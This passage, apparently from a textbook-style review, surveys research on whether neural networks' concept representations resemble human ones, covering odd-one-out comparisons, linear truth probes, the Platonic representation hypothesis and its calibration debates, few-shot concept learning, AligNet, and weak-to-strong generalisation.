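Companies rarely disclose the size or training data of their commercial chatbots, so the scores Athreya and Malladi collected can't show what makes a model's concepts human-like. Open-weight language models, which anyone can download and inspect, allow a better comparison. Studdiford and colleagues compared 77 of them, ranging from 100 million to 42 billion weights.

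### What predicts a human-like arrangement

The researchers chose 128 THINGS concepts, such as lion, banjo and car. They asked each model 35,000 questions about which of two items was more similar to a third. They used the answers to place each concept in a 30-dimensional space, so that concepts the model often judged similar lay close together. The human positions came from people's odd-one-out choices for THINGS.

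To compare the two arrangements, the researchers shifted, rotated and scaled the model's points to fit the human ones as closely as possible, a procedure called Procrustes analysis. The score is

R² = 1 − (squared distances that remain after fitting)/(total squared spread of the human points)

so a perfect match scores 1. The table shows how features of the models related to this score, first separately and then in a regression that included all of them. Two of the rows concern width. A language model represents each piece of text, or token, as a vector that passes from layer to layer, and the embedding width is the number of values in this vector. The MLP width is the number of units in the blocks that process each vector separately.

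| Feature of the model | Correlation with R² on its own | Effect with all features included |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Significantly higher scores | Higher scores, strongest predictor |
| Embedding width | 0.54 | Higher scores |
| MLP width | 0.40 | Higher scores |
| Longest text it can read | 0.35 | Higher scores |
| Number of weights | 0.45 | None detected |
| Number of layers | 0.41 | None detected |
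| Amount of training text | 0.33 | None detected |
| Training on images as well as text | None detected | Lower scores |

Larger models and models with more training text had more human-like concepts, but neither feature added anything once the regression included the others. Size could still matter, since the number of weights in a language model depends mostly on its width and number of layers, and size adds little information to a regression that already includes both. The result suggests that width is part of what makes larger models more human-like. Studdiford and colleagues describe their evidence as only correlational, and confirming the effect of width would require training otherwise identical models at different widths.

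Instruction tuning is further training on examples of instructions and good responses. Its effect is hard to interpret because the scores come from the models' answers rather than their internal activations. A model without this training only continues text, so it might have human-like concepts but score lower because it answers the questions erratically. Models that did better on a test of following instructions also had more human-like arrangements, with a correlation of 0.68. The researchers used answers so that people and models would take the same kind of test, and because nobody knows which layer to compare across so many model designs.

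Developers have published versions of a few model families from successive stages of training. These models' scores rose after training on demonstrations and again after training on preferences between answers. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers changed the scores less.

The main results also held for 213 emotion words, so they aren't limited to concrete objects. Among the objects, the models matched people better on furniture and containers than on animals and food, and they did worse on words with several meanings.

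Two comparisons suggest that more capable models don't always have more human-like concepts. GPT-5.4 scored lower than some open models that did much worse on standard benchmarks, and it also did poorly on Athreya and Malladi's triplets. FastText, a much smaller and older system that gives every word one fixed vector, scored notably high. Much of how people arrange concepts can therefore be recovered from simple statistics of which words occur together, as Nava and Wyart's proof would suggest.

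### How truth becomes separable

An arrangement score covers many concepts at once, while separability measures how cleanly a flat boundary picks out a single concept. In many language models, such a boundary divides true statements, like "2 + 2 = 4", from false ones, like "The capital city of France is Rome".

Language models learn by predicting the next token in text that nobody has labeled as true or false. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) argue that models learn to separate true statements from false ones because false statements tend to occur together. In a collection of news articles, about 2% of the events mentioned with certainty had not happened. Two such mentions occurred in the same article about twice as often as they would by chance. A model that detects one false claim can therefore predict the next claim better.

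The researchers built an artificial language to test this. Each example consists of two statements, such as the capital of one country followed by the capital of another. With probability ρ both are true, and otherwise both answers are random. If the model can tell from the first statement which case it is in, its average loss on the second answer falls by

H(ρ) = −ρ·log₂ρ − (1 − ρ)·log₂(1 − ρ)

bits, provided there are many possible answers. This is 1 bit when half the examples are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are.

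A one-layer model trained on 99% true examples learned in two phases. Within 1,000 batches, it had memorised the facts and gave the correct answer with near certainty, even after a false statement. True and false examples became linearly separable only after about 7,500 batches. At about the same time, the model became less confident after false statements, which lowered its loss. This second phase came later when false examples were rarer, and it did not occur when all examples were true.

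The model reached this separation by comparing each statement with the fact it had memorised. The vectors for a subject and an answer roughly cancel only when the answer is correct. In an invented two-dimensional example, a true statement gives the point (1, 0), and false ones give (1, 2) and (1, −2). No straight line separates the true point from the false ones, because it lies between them. The model then rescales every vector to the same length, a standard step called normalisation. The true point stays at (1, 0), and the false ones move to about (0.45, 0.89) and (0.45, −0.89), so the line where the first value is 0.7 now separates them.

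Ravfogel and colleagues tested successive checkpoints (saved versions) of Pythia-6.9B, a model with 6.9 billion weights, to see whether a real language model learns in the same order. Each test put several statements, either all true or all false, before a final one. In the table, recall is how often the model's top prediction completed the final statement correctly. Extra uncertainty is how much more widely the model spread its predictions, measured by entropy, after false statements than after true ones. AUC is the chance that a linear probe scores a random true context higher than a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

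| Training step | Recall | Extra uncertainty after false statements | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.001 | 0.383 |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.219 | 0.587 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.286 | 0.667 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.355 | 0.754 |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.421 | 0.802 |
| 100,000 | 83.5% | 0.479 | 0.818 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.831 |

The model's size stayed the same, so training alone made truth more separable. But the two phases overlapped, with separability already rising while the model was still memorising facts, perhaps because training kept introducing new ones. Small differences between rows mean little, because the untrained model scored well below 0.5 and the AUC dropped to 0.783 at step 130,000 before recovering. The researchers found no sign that normalisation produced the separation in Pythia, where it built up gradually over many layers. The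 artificial language shows one way a truth boundary can form, but it may form differently in large models.

In Llama-3-8B, a probe separated true statements from false ones with over 95% accuracy in all middle and late layers. This figure can't be compared with Pythia's 0.831, which is an AUC from a different test. The distinction also affected Llama's answers. The correct answer was four to five times less probable after false statements than after true ones. When the researchers shifted the model's activations along the direction from false to true, the correct answer became more probable again.

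In the artificial language, the "true" answer is the one that occurs most often with a given subject. A model that learned truth this way would group a popular misconception with true statements.

Models learn other concepts at different rates. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) tracked how well models separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. They could do this early in training for irregular past participles, but stayed close to chance on one kind of subject-verb agreement.

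### Width and arbitrary labels

Wider models also seem to separate some abstract concepts better. In *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025) trained linear probes to distinguish descriptions of pleasant situations (such as a message from someone you like) from unpleasant ones (such as a friend who fails to turn up). The probes were clearly more accurate on models with more than 2,000 hidden dimensions than on narrower ones.

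Part of such an advantage could come from geometry alone. On a sheet of paper, a straight line can separate any labelling of three points that don't lie in a row. With four points at the corners of a square, it can produce 14 of the 16 possible labellings, failing only on the two that give opposite corners the same label and adjacent corners different labels. In general, a flat boundary in D dimensions can produce every labelling of D + 1 points in general position. A probe on a model with 2,000 dimensions could therefore fit 500 prompts perfectly even if the labels were random.

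Teo and colleagues give a bound on how well linear classifiers of limited weight can fit random labels. For normally distributed representations, the bound scales as √(D/N), where D is the width of the representation and N is the number of examples. Quadrupling the width therefore doubles the bound, while using four times as many examples halves it.

Wider spaces make any labelling easier to fit, even a meaningless one. But a probe that fits random labels will still be right only half the time on new items, so a probe's accuracy on its own training examples is very weak evidence that the model has learned a concept.

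Testing a probe on new examples does not always rule out memorisation either. Suppose someone divides emotions arbitrarily, with joy, anger and pride in one group and love, fear and shame in the other. A probe on a wide model might learn to recognise each emotion separately and sort new sentences about joy or fear correctly, but it would have no basis for placing disgust. Teo and colleagues tested their probes on emotions left out of training, so memorising the training emotions can't explain their result. However, their experiment does not show that width itself produced the improvement, because the models came from different families and wider models usually have more weights and more training text.

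Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, measured how much of a probe's success comes from memorising words. They trained probes on 25 language models to predict two properties of words in sentences, the base form (*walk* for *walked*) and the inflection (such as past tense or plural). They also gave each word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones.

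| Property | Probe accuracy in English | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Base form | 0.8 to 1.0 in early layers, lower in later ones | Close to zero |
| Inflection | 0.9 to 1.0 in nearly all layers | 0.4 to 0.6 |

In the early layers, probes predicted base forms well, but they predicted random labels about as well, so their accuracy is poor evidence that the models group *walk* with *walked*. Probes predicted inflection much better than random labels. However, predicting base forms and predicting inflection were not equally difficult, because there are far more base forms than inflections. More powerful, nonlinear probes were more accurate on base forms but less selective, which suggests that they memorised more.

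Li and Subramani also tested checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-2-7B. Selectivity for inflection rose quickly and then stayed about the same. For base forms, accuracy tended to fall during training while selectivity slowly rose.

A model's stated width can also be misleading. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, a few directions with extremely large activations accounted for over 90% of the variance. Probes still worked in these layers because they can use directions with little variance, but shifting activations along a concept's direction had less effect.

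### The Platonic representation hypothesis

If larger models have more human-like concepts, they might also be converging on the same concepts as one another. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and texts are the shadows, and a model that learns enough from either would recover the world behind them.

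For evidence, the researchers compared each item's nearest neighbours in two models. They found the k closest items in each model and calculated the share that the two models had in common. Suppose k is 3 and a vision model places a photograph of a dog closest to photographs of a wolf, a cat and a fox. If a language model places the dog's caption closest to the captions for the wolf, the cat and a leash, the overlap is two thirds. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average overlap across all items.

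Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks agreed more with one another than weaker models did. Language models that were better at predicting text also agreed more with vision models on Wikipedia pictures and their captions. CLIP, which learned from captions, agreed with language models more than other vision models did, but this agreement fell after further training on ImageNet labels.

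Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence:

- **More tasks.** Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, which is the contravariance principle again.
- **More capacity.** If a best representation exists, two small networks may be unable to express it and settle on different approximations. Two large networks are more likely to reach it.
- **A preference for simplicity.** Training favours simple solutions. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, explain that greater scale is supposed to strengthen this preference and leave fewer representations to choose from.

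The argument from capacity depends on the other two arguments. A larger network can express the best representation, but it can also express many more alternatives, so something else has to make it learn the best one. The argument also assumes that the same representation is best for every network. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that this may fail when networks receive different information. For example, touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

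### Correcting for chance agreement

Larger models can score higher on measures of agreement for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two such reasons. One is width, which affects a common measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA). CKA compares two models' tables of similarities between all pairs of items, on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlike RSA, it includes the tables' diagonals, where each item is compared with itself. Each item is very similar to itself in both models, so the tables look somewhat alike even when the models have nothing in common.

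Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give a formula for the average CKA between two models after someone has randomly mismatched their m items:

chance CKA = √(p₁·p₂)/(m − 1)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' effective dimensions, which measure how many directions their points spread over. With 1,024 items, chance alone gives about 0.10 if both models have an effective dimension of 100, and about 0.29 if both have 300. The chance level for the mutual nearest-neighbour score is k/(m − 1), or about 0.01 when k is 10. It doesn't depend on width.

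The other reason is depth, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 40 layers each give 1,600. Even if every score were due to chance, the highest of 1,600 would usually exceed the highest of 144.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects at once by permutation. They shuffle the captions so that each picture has the wrong one, recompute the score for every pair of layers, and keep the highest. After many shuffles, they set a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The corrected, or calibrated, score is

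(observed score − threshold)/(1 − threshold)

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. Suppose a small model scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20, and a large one scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.32. Their calibrated scores are 0.125 and 0.118, so the large model's apparent advantage disappears.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for a Procrustes measure from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85, as expected, because that score's chance level is low and constant. More capable language models agreed more with vision models about which items were neighbours, but the trend was much weaker for how far apart the items were. They therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian representation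 hypothesis", which holds that networks converge only on which items are near each other.

Studdiford and colleagues also used a Procrustes score, but the same objection applies less to their results because they gave every model's concepts 30 dimensions, regardless of the model's width. They also compared one set of positions per model rather than searching through its layers.

### Objections to the correction

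In October 2026, Shi and colleagues argued that the correction can remove a real trend because the highest observed score and the threshold may come from different layers. For example, in a hypothetical pair of models with two layer comparisons, A and B, A has the highest observed score, while B has the highest chance level because its layers spread over more dimensions.

| | A: observed | A: chance level | B: chance level | Calibrated highest score | A calibrated alone |
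|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Larger model | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.36 |

Agreement at A improves with size, but the calibrated highest score falls because the chance level at B rises. The threshold is reasonable for testing whether a search through all the layers has found more agreement than chance would, but it is less suitable for measuring how agreement grows with size.

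Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. For each vision model, they took each language model's highest CKA score over all layers and calculated the rank correlation between these scores and language model size. They then averaged the correlations over the vision models.

| Language-model family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
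| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In the first three families, the chance level grew at least as fast as the observed score. In Pythia, it grew more slowly, and the trend remained. When the researchers chose the layer in advance, either the middle one or the last one, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. A version of CKA that removes the chance level from every comparison also kept its trend.

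This weakens the case against global convergence but doesn't prove that it happens. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a significant trend. The researchers expected calibrating each pair of layers separately, before taking the highest score, to preserve the trend in LLaMA-1, but it reversed that trend too. The results also depended on how extreme activations were treated. With a simpler treatment than the one Huh and colleagues used, agreement halfway through the BLOOMZ models fell with size, on both CKA and the nearest-neighbour score.

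In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) raised a different objection. Comparing CKA with the nearest-neighbour score doesn't isolate the difference between global and local structure, because CKA depends on distances, while the nearest-neighbour score depends only on which items are neighbours. As a global measure that doesn't compare distances, they used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. Agreement on these links increased with model size, even after calibration. The trend weakened when they also required the lengths of the links to match.

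Yet the tree may not capture much global structure. It always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared. The overlap in trees therefore mostly repeats the overlap in nearest neighbours.

### Close neighbours and the overall arrangement

*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, October 2026) seems to contradict the Aristotelian hypothesis. It reports that 16 language models agreed much less about close neighbours than about the overall arrangement of sentences. Wu and Khosla used a form of RSA that can give more weight to pairs of sentences that lie close together. The average score was about 0.53 over all pairs, about 0.31 when each sentence's neighbourhood covered a fifth of the collection, and about 0.10 when it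 covered half a percent.

The two papers measure different things. Gröger and colleagues measured how agreement changes as models become more capable, while Wu and Khosla measured how high it is at each scale. Both results could hold for the following invented scores:

| | Agreement among close neighbours | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two weaker models | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Two stronger models | 0.15 | 0.50 |

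Agreement grows only among close neighbours, but it is always lower there than overall.

The measures also differ in whether the order of neighbours matters. If one model ranks a dog's nearest neighbours as wolf, fox, cat and another ranks them as cat, fox, wolf, the nearest-neighbour score is perfect because the three neighbours are the same, but the weighted RSA would count the reversed order as disagreement. The weighted RSA also compares pairs whose distances differ only slightly, so small errors can change their ranking. This may account for part of the drop to 0.10.

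In a larger collection of pictures, each picture's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it, so comparing neighbours becomes a finer test of whether two models agree. When Shi and colleagues increased a collection from 256 to 16,384 pictures, the typical overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The overlap expected from unrelated models fell even faster, so the measured overlap rose from about twice chance to about 14 times chance.

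### Agreement between models and agreement with people

Language models could have similar internal representations because they share a design or because they learned from similar text. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) measures this similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA) and reports an average of 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between untrained ones with random weights. Untrained models have learned no concepts, so two models can have a high CKA without any learned concepts.

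Wu and Khosla found something similar by changing the sentences. Agreement between the models was still 0.31 for lists of invented words, compared with about 0.48 for sentences with a single invented word. They also gave one model sentences like "The president advised the doctor" and the other model the same sentences with the roles reversed. Agreement hardly changed, although to a person the reversal changes who advised whom. But adding or removing a negation lowered agreement from 0.43 to 0.18.

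Strong agreement between two models also only loosely limits how much either agrees with people. Suppose two models' similarity tables correlate at 0.8, and the first model's table correlates at 0.5 with the human table. The second model's correlation with the human table could then be anything from −0.12 to 0.92. Finding the actual value requires comparing the second model with people directly.

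López-Cardona and colleagues reviewed 25 studies that compared models with brain scans of people reading, listening or watching. They reasoned that if models and brains both converge on a representation of the real world, larger models should match brains better. Several studies found that they do, and the reviewers concluded that the evidence supports the hypothesis.

But most of these studies predicted brain activity with a linear map from a model's activations, and a wider model gives this map more inputs. In one of the reviewed studies, Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same design and width. When they accounted for width, the benefit of size shrank or reversed. In another, Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, matched the brain almost as well as models trained on billions.

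## Learning a concept from few labels after large-scale pretraining

Human labels are scarce compared with the images and text available for pretraining, the first, large-scale stage of training. A pretrained network may need anywhere from one labelled example to thousands to learn a new concept. A few labels carry too little information to create new features, so training on them mostly selects among features the network already has. The number of labels needed therefore depends on how the concept's examples are arranged in the network's representation.

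### A formula for the error

In *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022) calculated this dependence for a very simple learner. For each of two concepts, a and b, the learner averages the network's representations of m labelled pictures to form a prototype. It then assigns every new picture to the concept with the nearer prototype, without changing the network.

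The pictures of a concept form a cloud of points in the representation space. For new pictures of concept a, the share of errors is H(SNR), where H(x) is the chance that a normally distributed number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 exceeds x. SNR stands for signal-to-noise ratio, and its main terms are

SNR = ½ × (S + B/m) / √(1/(D·m) + V_b/m + V_a)

| Term | Definition | Effect of a higher value |
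|---|---|---|
| S, signal | Squared distance between the centres of the two clouds, divided by the squared size of cloud a | Fewer errors |
| B, bias | Squared size of cloud b divided by that of cloud a, minus 1 | Fewer errors on a |
| D, dimension | Number of directions in which cloud a spreads substantially | Fewer errors |
| V_a and V_b, overlap | How far each cloud spreads along the line between the two centres | More errors |

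The dimension D is (ΣRᵢ²)²/ΣRᵢ⁴, where Rᵢ is the cloud's radius in direction i. It is 50 for a cloud with the same radius in 50 directions, and close to 1 for a cloud that stretches mainly along one line. The learner compares a new picture with only a few labelled ones, so a high dimension helps by keeping the distances between pictures of the same concept close to a typical value. In a low-dimensional cloud, these distances vary a lot by chance.

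The bias matters most when labels are few. One picture from a widely scattered concept gives a poor estimate of the concept's centre, so new pictures of that concept often lie nearer to the other concept's prototype.

In two invented pairs of concepts, all the clouds have the same size, so B is zero, and D is 50. In the well-separated pair, S is 1 and both overlaps are 0.01. In the poorly separated pair, the centres are closer together, so S is 0.2 and the overlaps shrink in proportion, to 0.002. With one label per concept, the noise in the well-separated pair is √(0.02 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.2, so the SNR is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5.

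| | One label per concept | Five labels | Unlimited labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well separated | SNR 2.50, error 0.6% | SNR 3.95, error 0.004% | SNR 5.00, error below 0.0001% |
| Poorly separated | SNR 0.65, error 26% | SNR 1.25, error 11% | SNR 2.24, error 1.3% |

With the prototype method, no number of labels brings the poorly separated pair to the accuracy that the other pair reaches with one. More labels locate the centres more precisely, but they don't reduce V_a, which comes from variation among the new pictures. A linear classifier that also accounts for the shape of the clouds can do better, but in the researchers' tests it had no real advantage until there were more than about eight labels per concept.

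The formula has no term for agreement with people, but people decide which pictures belong to each cloud. If a network arranges photographs mainly by background, its pictures of dogs will be scattered among pictures of other things in similar places. The cloud for "dog" is then wide, which makes S small and each label less useful. A network trained only with coarse labels, such as "animal" and "tool", may instead leave the clouds for dogs and cats very close together.

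### New concepts in a trained network

Sorscher and colleagues tested the formula on a ResNet-50 trained on the standard 1,000 ImageNet categories. They took 1,000 other concepts from the larger ImageNet collection and ran the prototype learner on every pair. It classified 92.0% of new pictures correctly with one label per concept and 98.6% with five. With five labels per concept, it scored 56% using representations from an untrained ResNet-50 and 66% using raw pixels.

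The formula also predicted which pairs would be difficult. In some pairs, the learner recognised one category much better than the other. With one labelled example of each flower, it recognised 87% of prairie gentians but only 44% of plumbagos, which is worse than guessing.

Networks trained on more categories learned new ones better, as the results on data diversity would suggest. Across network designs, accuracy with few labels correlated at 0.92 with ImageNet accuracy. The original odd-one-out study found almost no correlation between ImageNet accuracy and agreement with people. A network can therefore be very good at learning narrow new categories from a few pictures without arranging objects as people do.

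A concept's name can replace the labelled pictures. The researchers took word vectors learned from text alone and used Procrustes analysis to fit them to the network's representations of its 1,000 familiar categories. They then mapped the names of new concepts in the same way and used the results as prototypes. Accuracy was 93.4%, slightly higher than with one labelled picture per concept.

The learner did almost as well with about 200 of ResNet-50's 2,048 final activations as with all of them. The pictures of a typical concept spread over about 35 dimensions, and using fewer units hurts performance little as long as their number is much larger than 35.

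Brains and networks seem to reach this ability in different ways. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2024) applied the same theory to brain scans. Differences in accuracy between regions of the human visual cortex came from the distance between the clouds' centres, while those between layers of artificial networks came mostly from the number of dimensions.

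*Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* gives a related formula for the error on sets of tasks that depend on the same underlying properties. One of its terms lowers the error when a network encodes independent properties in uncorrelated directions. Uselis and colleagues found this kind of structure in networks trained on most combinations of colour and shape.

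### Why the curve is U-shaped

If people supply the labels, a network whose representations are arranged like theirs should need fewer labels. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) formalized this intuition in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*. Surprisingly, their analysis predicts that networks whose representations agree very little with people's should also need few labels.

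In their theory, a teacher describes a new object by answering questions such as "is it closer to the dog or to the hammer?" The student uses the answers to locate the object in its own representation. Let ε be the share of such questions on which the two disagree. If the disagreements occur at random, each answer conveys

C = 1 + ε·log₂ε + (1 − ε)·log₂(1 − ε)

bits, and the number of answers needed grows as 1/C.

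| Agreement between teacher and student | Answers needed, compared with perfect agreement |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.9 times as many |
| 70% | 8.4 times as many |
| 60% | 34 times as many |
| 50% | No number is enough |
| 10% | 1.9 times as many |

At 50%, the teacher's answers are unrelated to the student's representation. At 10%, nearly every answer is the opposite of what the student's representation predicts, so a student with this information can flip them all.

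Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested the prediction on 491 vision models, using over 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. They gave each model between 1 and 80 labelled pictures per class from CIFAR-100. The five models that best matched people's judgments learned far better than the rest at every number of labels, while the five that matched them least tended to do better than the five closest to average. How far a model was from the average match, in either direction, predicted about 20% of the variance in accuracy with one label per class.

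The models showed the same pattern on unusual pictures of ImageNet categories. The table gives the average accuracy of each group of five, with agreement measured by Pearson correlation.

| Agreement with people | Photographs that fool most classifiers | Paintings, toys and other renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 59.9% | 61.6% | 48.1% |
| Average | 10.3% | 39.2% | 26.9% |
| Lowest | 30.9% | 51.3% | 38.1% |

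The results have the predicted shape, but they are weak evidence for the explanation. In the theory, the curve is lowest at 50% agreement, but the test measured distance from the average of the 491 models. For the low end of the curve to fit the theory, the models there would have to reverse most human judgments, for instance by placing dogs nearer to hammers than to cats.

Differences between kinds of model could also produce the low end. All the BEiT models, which learn by filling in hidden parts of pictures, had very low agreement with people but high accuracy with few labels. In terms of Sorscher and colleagues' formula, such a model may separate the classes well, which is all a classifier needs, but arrange them differently than people do.

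The theory also treats disagreements as random, but real disagreements often have a common cause, such as a preference for texture over shape. Averaging over repeated questions reduces random errors but doesn't remove a consistent preference.

The relationship was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look least like the pictures people had compared. Pretraining on the larger version of ImageNet and some other training choices raised both agreement and accuracy with few labels, but making ResNets deeper raised only agreement. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that high agreement is often sufficient for learning from few labels but not necessary. They expect agreement to be the wrong goal in fields like protein folding, where people have no useful intuitions to copy.

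### AligNet

The 491 models differed in many ways, so comparing them cannot show that raising a model's agreement with people makes labels more useful. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested this more directly by changing existing models. Their method, AligNet, uses a small set of human judgments to train a teacher model, which produces judgments for a far larger set of images.

The teacher was a large version of SigLIP with a linear probe fitted to people's odd-one-out choices on THINGS. The probe's training targets were probabilities that reflected how uncertain people were about each triplet. A penalty kept the probe close to a plain rescaling to preserve which pictures were near neighbours. The teacher reached 61.7% accuracy on test triplets, against a ceiling of about 67%.

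The human choices covered only one picture of each of the 1,854 THINGS objects. To cover more images, the researchers ran the teacher on ImageNet and sorted its representations into clusters of similar images. They then made new triplets with two images from one cluster and one from another. For each triplet, the teacher assigned each pair a probability of being the most similar. For a dog, a cat and a hammer, these might be 0.73 for dog and cat, 0.15 for dog and hammer, and 0.12 for cat and hammer.

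Finally, they trained student models to give the same probabilities. The students were existing vision models that had learned from labels, from captions or without either. A second penalty discouraged large changes to the students' weights, to protect the fine distinctions these models had already learned.

| Kind of triplet | Students before | Students after | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
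| Broad distinctions | 36.1% to 57.4% | 65.7% to 68.6% | 61.9% |
| Fine distinctions | 46.0% to 62.9% | 58.9% to 62.9% | 65.9% |
| Boundaries between categories | 70.4% to 93.7% | Up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The largest gains were on broad distinctions, where ordinary training had left the most room for improvement. Images from the same basic-level category moved closer together, and images from different superordinate categories moved apart. One classifier placed lizards near plants and fruit of similar colour or texture before the change, and near other animals afterwards.

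The students also became uncertain about the same triplets as people. On broad distinctions, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times was at most 0.18 before training and about 0.5 afterwards.

To test whether the new arrangement made labels more useful, Muttenthaler and colleagues gave four models one labelled picture per class from each of ten collections. Accuracy rose in 32 of the 40 cases. DINOv2's accuracy on a collection of cat and dog breeds rose to 2.7 times its earlier level, even though pulling the members of a category together might have made breeds harder to tell apart. Accuracy on photographs that fool most classifiers rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

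Some of these gains could come from what SigLIP had already learned rather than from the human judgments. When an AligNet model and an unaligned comparison model gave different answers for a triplet, every participant agreed with the AligNet model more often than with the other. This shows that the human judgments affected the arrangement, but not how much of the gain in accuracy came from them and how much came from SigLIP.

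### Training chatbots on reasons for human choices

In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition via Behavior-Derived Semantic Dimensions*, E, Du and colleagues (2026) used human triplet choices to train multimodal models, which are language models that also accept images. Because these models produce text, the researchers trained them to state a reason and then choose.

The reasons came from the 66 numbers that Hebart and colleagues had used to describe each THINGS object, which they had fitted to 4.70 million choices. For each triplet, the researchers removed one of the 66 dimensions at a time and recalculated the probability of the human choice. They took the dimension whose removal changed the probability most, such as "animal", to be the main reason for the choice. A language model then turned that dimension into a written explanation.

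They trained three versions of Qwen3-VL, with about 4, 8 and 30 billion weights, on 80,000 such triplets mixed with 228,000 ordinary examples of tasks with images. On 453,642 new triplets, the trained models matched between 56.21% and 56.99% of human choices. The original models matched fewer, whether they answered at once or reasoned first. Larger models did almost no better than smaller ones.

AligNet's teacher scored higher, at 61.7%, but it was tested on different triplets and through its representations instead of written answers. AligNet extends human judgments to new images, while E and colleagues add an explanation to each judgment. Nobody asked the participants for their reasons, so the explanations the models learned fit the choices but may not match the participants' actual reasons. The 80,000 triplets also depend on far more than 80,000 human choices, because all 4.70 million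 choices were used to derive the 66 dimensions.

The effect on other abilities was mixed:

| Model | MMMU, before and after | MMBench, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | 48.4%, 51.6% | 83.0%, 81.4% |
| 8 billion weights | 50.7%, 54.2% | 83.9%, 83.9% |
| 30 billion weights | 53.2%, 57.6% | 87.4%, 83.9% |

MMMU and MMBench are general tests of multimodal models. E and colleagues also report that the trained models' representations became more similar to brain scans of people viewing photographs. Their brain maps can show only increases, because they replaced every decrease with a value close to zero. They describe the decreases as tiny and due to noise.

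### Students that surpass their teachers

AligNet's teacher makes mistakes, and people will too when they judge work that is too difficult for them. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this problem using a weak language model in place of the human judge. They trained strong pretrained models on the weak model's labels and found that the strong models consistently did better than the weak model. They called this weak-to-strong generalisation.

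The prototype learner can make fewer errors than the teacher that labels its examples. Suppose that, in the student's representation, dogs are centred on −1 and cats on +1 along some direction, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The teacher mislabels a random 20% of each. With many labels, the student's dog prototype is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6, and its cat prototype is 0.6. The midpoint between them is still zero, so the student misclassifies only about 2% of the animals, compared with the teacher's 20%.

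This works only if the representation already separates the two concepts. If the centres were at −0.25 and +0.25, the midpoint would still be correct, but the student would misclassify 31% of examples and do worse than its teacher.

Systematic errors do not cancel this way. If the teacher labels every animal on grass as a dog, the direction between the prototypes partly encodes grass, and the student learns the mistake along with the concept. With long training, strong models also start to copy the weak model's errors, so Burns and colleagues found it important to stop early.

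### A proof that the starting point matters

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how the effect depends on pretraining. In its mathematical model, each input is a point in d-dimensional space, and the true concept is one direction in that space. The correct answer is f(z), where z is the input's position along the true direction and f is a fixed curve. The teacher uses the same curve but a somewhat wrong direction. The student starts with its own direction and adjusts it to match the teacher's answers.

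The proof concerns hard concepts, for which the first and second derivatives of f both average zero over the inputs. One example is f(z) = z³ − 3z, where z is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Its first derivative, 3z² − 3, averages zero because z² averages 1, and its second derivative, 6z, averages zero because z does. A student far from the true direction therefore gets almost no information about how to turn toward it.

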